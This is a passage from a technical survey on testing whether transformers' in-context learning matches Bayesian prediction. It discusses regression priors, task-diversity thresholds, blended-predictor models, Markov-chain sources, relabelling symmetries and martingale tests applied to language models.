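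Noise is also necessary, because without it least squares and the Bayesian answer coincide and no prompt can separate them. In an experiment with eight coefficients, Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance and the prior variance, trained transformers under each combination, and compared them with ridge regression at several penalties on prompts with fewer than eight examples. In every case, the penalty that matched the transformer most closely was the Bayesian one, the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Least squares has no penalty to adjust, so it can't explain this pattern. This is better evidence than a close match at one noise level, because the network's behaviour changed with the variances as Bayes' rule implies it should.

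The number of examples is most informative when it is close to the number of coefficients. With eight coefficients, standard normal inputs and seven, eight or nine noisy examples, least squares has an infinite expected squared error, because some prompts barely constrain certain combinations of coefficients. With ten examples its mean squared distance from ridge regression is about 1.3, and with sixteen it is only about 0.05. (Near the dimension, a few terrible prompts dominate the average, so the median is safer.)

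Unequal input scales help distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian prediction. Compared with ridge regression, fifteen steps at rate 0.1 recover too much of the slope at x = 2 and too little at x = 0.2. When some inputs in a prompt vary a lot and others vary little, both errors occur at once, and changing the number of steps reduces one error but increases the other.

Unusual priors can separate whole classes of methods. Suppose there are two coefficients, each either 1 or −1, and no noise. Only the coefficients (1, −1) fit an example with inputs (1, 0.5) and output 0.5, so the posterior puts all its probability on them after that one example. Least squares gives (0.4, 0.2). *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* includes a larger version of this task, along with tasks whose coefficients are mostly zero, form a low-rank matrix or have very different prior variances. The transformers'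 errors and implied coefficients matched those of the exact Bayesian method, or of a strong substitute where no exact answer was available. Matching the Bayesian answer on the ±1 task rules out least squares, but not a method that looks through a list of possible coefficient vectors, because it would find the same answer.

### Giving each rival its best chance

The gradient step with rate 0.8 is too weak a baseline once inputs vary. With one example and standard normal inputs, its expected squared error on a new noise-free output is 1.48, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. The best fixed rate, 1/3.25 or about 0.31, reduces the error to 0.69, and the exact Bayesian method reduces it to 0.44. A network that beats the step at rate 0.8 might still be taking a step at rate 0.31, so the experimenter has to compare it with that step.

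A rival algorithm can reasonably be tuned to minimise either its loss on the task or its distance from the network. The second method gives the rival its best chance of matching the network, so a rejection is more convincing. The final comparison then needs fresh prompts, because a rival with adjustable settings can overfit the prompts used to tune it. Tuning also has a limit. If the learning rate may depend on the prompt, the best choice here is 1/(x² + 0.25), which makes the gradient step's predictions identical to those of ridge regression.

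When inputs have unequal scales, a fair comparison with gradient descent should include the preconditioned version studied in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). The paper analyses simplified transformers with linear attention and proves that certain critical points of their training loss implement this method, which rescales each step by the inverse of the inputs' covariance so that progress isn't slower in directions with little variation. A predictor that outperforms ordinary gradient descent on such inputs may therefore still be using a preconditioned form of it. To distinguish preconditioned gradient descent from ridge regression, a prompt needs inputs whose covariance is unlike the average, because the rescaling reflects the whole input distribution and doesn't adapt to each prompt.

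Newton's method does adapt. To solve a regression it needs the inverse of $S=X^\top X$, which it can approximate by repeating $M\leftarrow 2M-MSM$. If S is 4 and M starts at 0.1, the first three updates give 0.16, 0.218 and 0.246, approaching 1/4. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, asked whether transformers resemble this method more than gradient descent. They trained a separate output layer for each layer of the network and treated the successive predictions as the steps of an algorithm. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates, and gradient descent needed hundreds of steps to match the progress of some layers. Inputs with very unequal scales slow gradient descent severely but had little effect on the transformers or on Newton's method.

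Most of their experiments had no noise, so gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to least squares, which is the Bayesian answer there. A network that ran either method to completion would make the same final predictions as the reference. Their result is therefore about how the network reaches its answer, and it is compatible with exact Bayesian prediction. Comparing outputs can only distinguish procedures that compute different functions of the prompt.

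One of the measures that Fu and colleagues use, cosine similarity between implied coefficients, ignores the coefficients' overall size. After the observation (2, 2), for example, the slopes 0.94 and 3.2 have a cosine similarity of 1. The similarity is also 1 after one example with any number of coefficients, because ridge regression, least squares and a gradient step from zero all give multiples of the same vector. A squared distance would detect the difference in size.

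The algorithm that a network matches most closely can change with the network's size. On noise-free problems, the one-layer transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained were closest to a single gradient step. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and only those with eight or more were closest to least squares, which is the Bayesian answer on these problems. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* suggests that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can manage. The step at rate 0.31 is an example, since it is the best predictor of its kind for this prior. But testing this suggestion requires an independent measure of what a given network can compute. Otherwise, any error could be attributed to limited capacity and still count as approximate Bayesian inference.

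A report should give the network's distance from the Bayesian reference and from each alternative algorithm, as well as the distances between those predictors. If a network's squared distance is 0.010 from the reference and 0.012 from an alternative, but the reference and the alternative are only 0.0005 apart, the ranking means very little because the network differs from both far more than they differ from each other.

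### Two priors as rival hypotheses

Raventós and colleagues designed their test around the prior. Each training sequence used one vector of eight coefficients from a list of M, with fresh inputs and noise. The main transformer had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total.

The two references use the same likelihood and differ only in the prior, which is the finite task prior for the list predictor and the generating prior for ridge regression. Only the list predictor minimises the training loss, so with enough training the network should match it for every M.

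That held only for the short lists mentioned in the first section. With longer lists the network moved towards ridge regression, possibly just because it needed more training. To check, the researchers increased the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. The extra data moved the network towards the list predictor and away from ridge regression for lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ vectors, as the loss argument implies, but closer to ridge regression for lists of 2¹⁵ or more, even on the listed tasks. The direction changed at the same list length when they doubled the number of steps instead of the batch size. When they varied both but kept the number of sequences per task constant, the networks behaved identically.

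The result would mean little if the references were indistinguishable at that length, but a rough calculation suggests that they can be told apart. In eight dimensions, the nearest of 2¹⁵ random vectors is about 0.9 away from a typical new one. Given plenty of examples, the list predictor therefore has a squared error of roughly 0.8 on a new task, compared with about 0.27 for ridge regression after 15 examples. Halving the distance to the nearest vector would take 256 times as many vectors.

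Raventós and colleagues also designed prompts for which the two priors disagree strongly. They moved gradually between pairs of listed vectors, keeping the vector's length at the pair's average. Tasks near the ends of this path resemble listed ones, but those in the middle are new. With 32 listed vectors, the network's loss followed the list predictor's along the whole path, even in the middle, where the list predictor does poorly. With 1,024, the network did better than the list predictor in the middle but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge regression there.

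In the paper's title, "non-Bayesian" means that the network departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the finite set of training tasks. The network still comes close to the Bayesian predictor for the prior that generated those tasks. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that the network must be Bayesian with respect to its training tasks, but not the broader claim that its predictions match Bayes' rule under some prior.

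The researchers trained a smaller, four-layer transformer for much longer. Its threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors, and did not change when they used eight times as much data. With up to 2¹⁰ vectors, the network approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. This turning point came later as the number of vectors, M, increased, roughly in proportion to M^0.47. With more than 2¹⁰ vectors, the network never turned away, although extrapolating the trend placed the turning point well before the end of training. The researchers take this as evidence of a real change in how the networks learn, but they acknowledge that training was finite and that the learning rate was falling towards zero.

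The threshold depends on the network and its training as well as on the tasks. Penalising large weights lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat, and making the small transformer deeper or wider raised it. In other experiments with a larger transformer, the threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ vectors for eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. It was the same whether the coefficients were drawn from a Laplace or a normal prior. That last result is somewhat weaker because the comparison was with a network trained on unlimited tasks, not an exact reference, and two networks can make the same errors.

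### Networks that match neither reference

Many networks end up between the two predictors. One possible explanation is that the network stores its training tasks only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a third predictor, which replaces each listed vector with a small normal distribution centred on it. To make the comparison fair, they chose the width that gave this smoothed predictor its lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more vectors, the network still had a lower error, so smoothing every vector by the same amount can't explain its predictions, whatever the width.

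A network may also pass through one kind of behaviour on the way to another during training. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* repeated the regression experiment and measured the error on new tasks throughout training. With 2 to 8 listed vectors, the networks never handled new tasks well, and with 16 to 64 they did so partially. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹, the error fell until it matched ridge regression's and then rose again, leaving the networks between the two references at the end of training. The paper calls this pattern "forgetting", and others call it *transient generalisation*. From 2¹² upwards, the networks stayed close to ridge regression. A single test at the end of training would miss that the networks between the two references had earlier matched ridge regression.

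The training loss doesn't show the change either. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) used ten-dimensional inputs and prompts of 100 examples. The training loss kept falling with both ten and 100 training tasks, but the loss on new tasks rose with ten and fell steadily with 100. Posteriors recovered from networks' predictions, which a later section discusses, show the same kind of transition.

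A network may also treat some tasks differently from others, which an average over tasks can hide. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies Markov chains and gives each training chain its own memorisation score, the network's loss on that chain minus the loss of a predictor that generalises to new chains. A negative score means the network has learned something specific about the chain. When trained on more than about 2⁸ chains, the network memorised only some of them, and extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. Such a network would appear to fall between the two references on average, even if it closely followed one of them on each chain.

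A network can also apply different rules at different points in a prompt. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis et al., 2025) mixed labeled segments of several time series in one prompt. When a series resumes, the network can identify it from the label. It could also ignore the label, wait for the first new value and work out which series would have produced it, which is closer to Bayesian inference. The paper tested both hypotheses and found that the network used the label to predict the first value after a series resumed, and mostly used the observed values after that. It learned to use the observed values earlier in training, and the two methods relied on separate parts of the network. Distances should therefore be broken down by position as well as by task.

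### Fitting a blend of two Bayesian predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to explain the intermediate networks and the forgetting together. They describe a network's prediction as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictions, with weight p on the predictor for the finite task prior and 1 − p on the predictor for the generating prior. The weight depends on the number of training steps N and the number of training tasks:

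$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{list}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here ΔL is how much lower the list predictor's average loss is on training sequences. The K terms measure complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four programs and taking the smallest result. α, β and γ are free constants. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the simpler, general predictor gets most of the weight. The first term grows with N until the list predictor gets more weight. A longer list takes more space to store and usually has a smaller advantage in loss, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the number of steps before the switch.

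They tested the formula on linear regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In each setting they trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They fitted a single set of the formula's three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs, using 80% of the combinations of step count and task count and keeping 20% for testing. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension. The formula's predictions matched the networks' with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns and an agreement score of 0.92 in classification.

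An R² of 0.97 is less decisive than it looks, because rival rules often make highly correlated predictions. In the one-observation example with x = 1, ridge regression predicts the output of least squares with an R² of 0.96. More specific evidence comes from *relative distance*, which is 0 when a network matches the general predictor and 1 when it matches the list predictor. The fitted weights had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with relative distance, even though the researchers had not fitted them to it. But a network equally far from both predictors gets 0.5 whether it is midway between them or far from both, so the absolute distances, which the paper also gives, are essential.

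A single prompt usually can't refute such a flexible description, because some weight will reproduce any prediction between those of the two predictors. Several prompts together can, because the weight has to be the same for all of them. In the table above, a network that inferred a slope of 1.60 from the observation (1, 3) would be halfway between ridge regression and the average over listed slopes, so it should infer 0.87 from (2, 2). A slope of 3.2 there, as from the single gradient step, would contradict every possible blend. The formula is also more restrictive because it specifies how the weight changes with training. Fitting a separate weight to each combination of steps and tasks, as an earlier method did, would have required more than 900 parameters instead of three for many of the 72 cases.

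The formula also predicted that the switch to the list predictor would be abrupt, and that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. Both held in the urn experiments, although the last two switches came later than predicted. Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse.

Some choices protect the formula from failure. It doesn't apply early in training, and Wurgaft and colleagues set the starting point with a rule of thumb based on how well any blend of the two predictors fits the network. In three classification conditions, they multiplied the estimated size of the general predictor's code by five after the original estimate failed. Some networks also stopped moving towards the list predictor well before reaching it, which the formula doesn't allow. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this, but in one regression experiment it worked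 with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. The test data are also not very independent, because the held-out combinations come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so many are probably other checkpoints of the same training runs.

Wurgaft and colleagues say that their results refute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. They point to networks that still generalised well while their relative distance kept rising towards the list predictor. But relative distance can rise in this way while a network moves closer to ridge regression. Suppose the two references are 0.50 apart, and a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the list predictor falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Relative distance then rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The disputed regression networks were also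 trained on only 256 or 512 tasks, compared with 2¹⁵ in the original result, and with much less noise. The claim that a network trained on 2¹⁵ tasks would eventually switch to the list predictor is still an extrapolation.

The blend's weight depends on the training data and stays fixed during a prompt, whereas a Bayesian who was unsure which of the two priors was correct would also update that belief from the prompt, as in the earlier mixture of coin families. Suppose the two priors start out equally likely. The observation (1, 3) is about 390 times as probable under the normal prior as under the list of −0.8 and 0.8, so this Bayesian would infer a slope of almost exactly 2.40. The fixed blend with equal weights infers 1.60. The two accounts differ most on prompts from new tasks, which the list fits poorly. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks and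 name new tasks as an important next step.

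## Testing consequences: changed conditions, symmetries and coherence

Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit three constants before their formula could predict a network's behaviour, whereas an exact reference has none to fit. Once experimenters choose the task prior, the reference gives a definite answer to every prompt the prior allows, even one from a process on which the network never trained. The experimenters can therefore change the test conditions, calculate how the Bayesian predictor would respond, and check whether the network responds the same way.

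A correct prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than a matching learning curve. Training rewards low loss on ordinary sequences, so any good algorithm will have a learning curve close to the reference's. Training sets no target for the loss under changed conditions, where algorithms that agree on ordinary sequences may differ. Even when made in advance, a correct prediction favours the Bayesian algorithm only to the extent that rival algorithms would lose a different number of bits.

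### Six kinds of source

Feder and Urbanke designed their experiments of October 2026 around such predictions. Two of their sources, the coins and the secret code, have come up already. The other four use 64 symbols:

- In the *known-code* source, each symbol stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the code never changes. The two values follow separate Markov chains, so a predictor that knows the code has to learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table.
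- In the *uniform-base* source, each symbol has its own independent set of probabilities for what follows it. The sets share only a number L, from 0 to 8, and a higher L concentrates them on fewer symbols.
- In the *shared-base* source, a hidden ranking makes some symbols popular throughout the sequence, and each symbol's set of probabilities is a distorted version of this common distribution. At L = 0 there is no distortion.
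- The *pooled* source picks one of these three at random for each sequence.

The transformers had two, four or eight layers, with about 0.5, 3.5 and 26 million parameters respectively, and read up to 1,024 symbols, except for a smaller network used for the coins. The table gives each network's excess loss over the reference in bits per symbol. A slash separates two training runs, and ranges cover several test settings.

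| Source | Layers | Largest gap | Gap at the longest prompt compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known code | 2 | 0.124 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Known code | 4 | 0.044 / 0.049 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Secret code | 2 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.105 / 0.096 |
| Secret code | 8 | 0.025 / 0.022 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
| Uniform base | 2 | 0.087 | 0.024 to 0.068 |
| Uniform base | 4 | 0.037 / 0.041 | 0.00003 to 0.028 |
| Shared base | 2 | 0.217 / 0.220 | not given |
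| Shared base | 8 | 0.007 / 0.005 | −0.001 to 0.005 |
| Pooled (4 symbols) | 2 | 0.020 / 0.019 | 0.020 / 0.019 |
| Pooled (4 symbols) | 4 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.005 / 0.003 |

Two layers were clearly too few for the secret code. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 labels as one Markov chain is 0.124 bits worse than a predictor that knows the true parameters. The gap was slightly larger for the two-layer networks (0.143 and 0.134 bits), so their loss is no evidence that they had discovered the pairs.

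The first section noted that the successful eight-layer networks had also trained on four times as many sequences, so either depth or extra training could explain their success. With the larger amount of training, the two-layer networks improved only to 0.128 and 0.120 bits, so more data alone doesn't explain the eight-layer networks' 0.040 bits, though the learning-rate schedules differed too. Chance also mattered, since two four-layer networks with identical settings finished at 0.107 and 0.056 bits.

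Even the eight-layer networks fell short of the reference in the middle of a sequence, with the largest gap at 256 symbols. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the posterior over codes is neither flat nor settled at that point, and that the average over codes is then hardest to imitate. Over a whole sequence, the reference itself loses 27.5 bits because the code is unknown. The eight-layer networks lost another 9.6 and 8.5 bits, and the two-layer networks another 108 and 105.

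For the known code, the researchers also predicted how many symbols a predictor needs to come within 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 bits of one that knows the true parameters. They fixed these targets and saved all the Bayesian forecasts before running the network. In six of twelve comparisons, the two-layer network and the Bayesian reference reached the target at the same tested length. In the other six, the network reached it at the next tested length, which was about 20% longer.

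### Scrambled symbols

The first of four further tests scrambles the symbols of the known-code source in the same way throughout the sequence. Neither predictor has information about the scrambling, so both still decode each symbol with the old code, and the values they recover no longer follow two separate chains.

A small example shows why exact Bayesian prediction then has a permanent loss. Let each symbol stand for two bits, $u$ and $v$. The bit $u$ keeps its value with probability 0.9, and $v$ is a fresh fair coin toss. The next symbol has an entropy of 0.469 + 1 = 1.469 bits. Now suppose the scrambling replaces $u$ with a bit that is 1 when $u$ and $v$ differ. Each visible bit, compared with its own past, looks like a fair coin, so a predictor that allows only for two separate chains converges to an expected loss of 2 bits per symbol. The remaining pattern is in the relation between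 the two bits, but this predictor's prior rules out any connection between them. Its expected loss therefore stays 0.531 bits per symbol higher than necessary, however long the sequence is.

In general, the permanent excess loss is

$$H(u_{t+1}\mid u_t)+H(v_{t+1}\mid v_t)-H(u_{t+1},v_{t+1}\mid u_t,v_t),$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the decoded values of the symbol at step $t$, and $H$ is the entropy of what comes next given what is already known. Feder and Urbanke calculated this quantity from the transition tables of their test sequences, without fitting anything to the network. For chains with L = 4, the best pair of separate chains has an expected loss of 5.345 bits and the true entropy is 3.108, so the prediction was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the two-layer transformer's excess was 2.309 bits.

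The predicted excess of 2.237 bits applies to infinitely long sequences. At 1,024 symbols, the exact reference has an excess of 2.299 bits, and the network's was within 0.010 bits of that. A predictor that gave all 64 symbols equal probability would have an excess of 6 − 3.108 = 2.892 bits, and one that abandoned the pairs and learned the 64 symbols as one chain would eventually have none. The network had learned the same wrong assumption for this test as the Bayesian predictor.

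The same test with L = 1 is much weaker. The reference's excess was 1.039 bits and the transformer's was 1.040, but equal probabilities would give about 1.045, so almost any predictor that gave nearly equal probabilities would have passed. The close match with L = 4 also held only for long prompts. At 32 symbols, the two-layer network was still 0.209 bits worse than the reference, and a four-layer network was 0.062 bits worse.

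### One change or two

In another test, the sequence starts normally, but after 256 symbols one or both chains switch to a new transition table. The reference keeps averaging the old evidence with the new because its prior rules out changes to the tables.

Two changes should cost it exactly twice as much as one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true distributions of the two values, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the forecasts. Both the truth and the Bayesian forecast are products, so

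$$\log\frac{p_1p_2}{q_1q_2}=\log\frac{p_1}{q_1}+\log\frac{p_2}{q_2},$$

and the expected excess losses of the two chains add up. The chains have the same prior, so replacing either table adds the same expected amount.

With L = 4, one new table added 0.173 bits to the transformer's loss at 1,024 symbols. In theory, two new tables should add twice as much, or 0.345 bits (from unrounded figures). The measured value was 0.350, well within the sampling error of 0.011. This test is less demanding than it looks because theory supplied only the factor of two, which was applied to the transformer's own added loss from one table. Feder and Urbanke also point out that the factor applies to any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike, whether or not it is Bayesian.

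The total excess losses test Bayesian updating more directly. After one change, they were 0.239 bits for the transformer and 0.236 bits for the reference. After two changes, they were 0.416 and 0.417 bits. The transformer therefore recovered about as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assigns no probability to a change. A predictor that detected the change and discarded its old data would have recovered faster.

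### New symbols and repeated ones

When a symbol appears for the first time, the prompt contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, a Bayesian predictor can still learn from the rest of the sequence which symbols are common. In the uniform-base source, the rest of the sequence provides no useful information, so the correct forecast gives all 64 symbols equal probability. The correct forecast after a new symbol therefore depends on the training prior.

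The networks responded correctly in both cases. With L = 1 and 64 symbols in the prompt, the shared-base network's loss was 0.793 bits below that of equal probabilities, compared with 0.799 for the reference. The uniform-base network stayed within about 0.0005 bits of equal probabilities. The obvious alternative, predicting from how often each symbol has occurred so far, would have lost between 0.07 and 0.41 bits there. It also fails in the shared-base source with L = 8, where its loss was 0.211 bits above the reference's, compared with 0.012 for the transformer.

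The last test measures how much a transformer gains from copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed a symbol the last time it appeared. In the shared-base source, copying doesn't help at L = 0, where symbols are independent, but helps more as L increases. The researchers trained a second network on the same sequences with the symbols shuffled, so it could learn how often each symbol occurred but not which symbols tended to follow it. They compared the difference in loss between the two networks with the difference between two corresponding Bayesian predictors. At L = 3 and 64 symbols, access to the original order reduced loss by 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer, with standard errors of about 0.03.

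At L = 0, looking for an order that isn't there should slightly increase a predictor's loss. The transformers' loss did increase, but by about twice as much as the Bayesian predictor's. After 32 symbols, the increase was 0.031 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.067 and 0.061 bits for the transformers in the two runs.

The coin experiments include a clearer failure. The network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 was also tested on coins whose bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. By then there are usually about 77 more tails than heads, and each extra tail has multiplied the odds in favour of the 0.2 coin by four. The reference needs roughly another 128 tosses to cancel this evidence. The network changed its forecast sooner, and at 228 tosses its expected loss was 0.174 bits lower than the reference's. A network trained on uniformly spread biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its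 own reference in the same kind of test. The two-bias network probably departed from its reference because it had almost never seen a long sequence with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails, whereas under the uniform prior such sequences are as common as those with any other proportion of heads.

Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. Their evidence is also limited to at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters, with only one training run for some networks.

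### Relabelling the symbols

Some consequences of Bayes' rule follow from a symmetry of the prior, without any calculation of losses. Let σ be a relabelling of the symbols, and suppose that it leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged, so that $p(\sigma(c),\sigma(y))=p(c,y)$. Dividing by $p(\sigma(c))=p(c)$ gives

$$p(\sigma(y)\mid\sigma(c))=p(y\mid c).$$

Changing the labels in the prompt must change the labels in the forecast in the same way and leave the probabilities unchanged. In the permutation task, for example, swapping the names of two symbols throughout the prompt should only swap their names in the forecast.

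The rotation experiment of Dalal and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much can depend on labels. The reference starts with equal odds on an arbitrary permutation of the 16 symbols and a rotation, which adds a hidden number to every input. Under either hypothesis, the first input-output pair has probability 1/16, so it provides no evidence. If the sequence uses a rotation, that pair fixes the hidden number, and every later output has probability 1. If it uses an arbitrary permutation, the second output has probability 1/15 and the third has 1/14. The posterior probability of a rotation, after $k$ pairs that fit one, is therefore

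$$P_2=\frac{15}{15+1}=0.938,\qquad P_3=\frac{15\times14}{15\times14+1}=0.995.$$

The experimenters can also check this number in a network. After two pairs, 14 outputs remain, so an arbitrary permutation produces the rotation's output with probability 1/14. If a network gives that output a probability of 0.5, its implied probability of a rotation is (0.5 − 1/14)/(1 − 1/14) = 0.46. This implied probability was wrong by 0.04 on average with ordinary numbered symbols, and by 0.92 in the version with changing labels and a key.

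A Bayesian would do equally well in both versions, because the key supplies all the information that the new labels hide. In a control, Dalal and colleagues gave the symbols arbitrary labels but kept them the same for all sequences, and the entropy error fell from 1.28 bits to 0.009 bits. The error therefore arose because the labels changed from sequence to sequence, not because they were arbitrary.

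This control also shows how much the results vary for other reasons. A transformer normally starts training with random internal codes for its symbols, so the symbol "3" has no numerical meaning at first. Numbered symbols are then just another fixed labelling, and the two versions should be equally hard. But the error was 0.12 bits with numbered symbols and 0.009 bits with the fixed arbitrary labels. This thirteenfold difference probably comes from the details of training or from chance.

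Other experiments narrowed down the failure. One network learned to use the key to translate labels into numbers with 100% accuracy. Another had to translate a label, add a number and translate the result back, and it reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In the rotation task, giving a network the wrong key, or none, did not worsen its performance, so it was not using the key. It still correctly excluded outputs that had already been used, a rule that treats all labels alike. A network that applies only this rule therefore passes a relabelling test perfectly even though it misses every rotation.

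A predictor may also fail a relabelling test without departing from the Bayesian answer under its training prior. A network trained on numbered symbols scored 0.008 bits on them but 1.42 on relabelled ones. Its training prior had no keys, and under that prior a scrambled rotation is like any other permutation. The symmetry therefore holds only for relabellings that turn rotations into rotations, such as adding 3 to every symbol. An experimenter has to work out the prior's symmetries before testing for them.

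Networks can also fail when labels are stable. When the hidden rule multiplied by an unknown number and added another (modulo 17), the entropy error was 1.11 bits even with numbered symbols, and a network nine times larger did no better. By contrast, the small network could distinguish permutations that swap symbols in pairs from permutations that move them in cycles of three. Its implied probabilities were wrong by 0.001, with fixed or changing labels. If A leads to B, a single observation of whether B leads back to A can distinguish the two types.

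### Order and tomorrow's forecast

For exchangeable data, such as repeated tosses of one coin, there is a symmetry that holds under every prior. The probability of a sequence is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

and reordering the factors doesn't change the product. A Bayesian's forecast must therefore be the same for any order of the examples in the prompt. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the converse is also true: if a predictor's probabilities for sequences of every length are unaffected by order, then some prior exists under which all its forecasts are Bayesian.

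A related requirement connects forecasts made at different times. Before the next toss, a forecaster can work out what their following forecast will be if it lands heads and if it lands tails. The average of the two, weighted by their current probabilities, is

$$\sum_{y} p(y_{n+1}{=}y\mid c)\;p(y_{n+2}{=}1\mid c,y)=p(y_{n+2}{=}1\mid c)=p(y_{n+1}{=}1\mid c).$$

The first equality follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The second uses exchangeability, since swapping the next toss with the one after it doesn't change their joint probability. Today's forecast therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's, and a sequence of forecasts with this property is a *martingale*. New data will usually change the forecast, but a Bayesian can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because any such expectation should already be part of today's forecast.

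The coin rule for a uniform prior makes a good example. After $n_1$ ones in $n$ tosses the forecast is $q=(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. The next toss adds one to the numerator with probability $q$, and always adds one to the denominator, so the expected next forecast is

$$\frac{n_1+1+q}{n+3}=\frac{(n+2)q+q}{n+3}=q .$$

With 5 ones in 32 tosses, the forecast probability of a one is 0.176. It will rise to 0.200 if the next toss is a one and fall to 0.171 if it isn't. The average of these two values, weighted by the current forecast, is also 0.176. This equality fails for a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.8 after one head, 0.95 after two, and 0.5 after a head and a tail. After one head, this forecaster's expected next forecast is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is higher than the current 0.8 even though there has been no new toss.

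These tests compare a network's forecasts only with one another, so they don't require a known prior and can be used on a large language model, whose training data have no stated prior. For the same reason, passing them doesn't show that a network has the right prior. Showing that requires a comparison with the reference. Replacing the 1 and 2 in the coin rule with $a$ and $a+b$ gives the forecasts for a Beta(a, b) prior, and by the same algebra, the forecasts from any such prior pass the tests. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 also passes both tests perfectly, because it acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair.

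The martingale property is also weaker than order invariance. Suppose a forecaster moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, so that 0.5 becomes 0.55 after a head. The expected next forecast always equals the current one. But the forecast is 0.495 after a head then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail then a head, so order matters and the forecaster isn't Bayesian about an exchangeable sequence.

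Both tests assume that the forecaster models the data as exchangeable. In the earlier example with two coins and occasional swaps, the exact Bayesian forecast after one head is 0.644 for the next toss and 0.615 for the one after, because the coin is more likely to have been swapped by then. So this forecaster violates the martingale property even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

### Language models

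Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied these ideas to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Their motivating example is a clinical trial with half its results available. If a company asked a model to generate the missing patients, the prediction for a given patient shouldn't depend on whether the model generated that patient first or last.

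In the main experiment, the prompt listed 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and stated that they were independent draws from the same distribution. The model then generated 25 or 100 more tosses, one at a time, and Falck and colleagues repeated this 200 times. One statistic compared the average of the first half of the generated tosses with the average of the second half. Another compared how closely a generated toss was related to the next toss and to a later one. Both differences should be zero apart from sampling error. To estimate this error, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian coin predictor with a uniform prior. Using a very different prior changed the resulting intervals by only about 0.0001, so the test still doesn't require a known prior.

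Most models passed with 25 generated tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were much more frequent with 100 tosses. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a list of patients with symptoms and diagnoses written out in words. Another test measured how much the generated averages varied between repetitions, which indicates how uncertain the model is about the bias. This variation should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3 was closer to the Bayesian rate.

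Falck and colleagues concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. Their weakest evidence, as they partly acknowledge, is the failures on long continuations, where errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong in 22% of continuations of length 25 and 63% of those of length 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on numbers and patients are harder to attribute to accumulated errors.

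The tests assume that the model treats the tosses as independent draws, as described in the prompt. But a model trained on human text might give some probability to lists that drift or have a pattern, and then its forecasts should depend on order, as in the example with swapped coins. The results still count against the claim that the models treat such data as exchangeable and update accordingly, which is the version of the Bayesian hypothesis that theories of in-context learning usually need.

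*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's total log loss can still be close to a Bayesian's if its forecasts differ only slightly. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a reasoning model's initial belief predicts the direction in which the model will revise it. If it does, the model is entrenching its belief instead of responding to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale analysis of Falck and colleagues to stabilising language models' beliefs.

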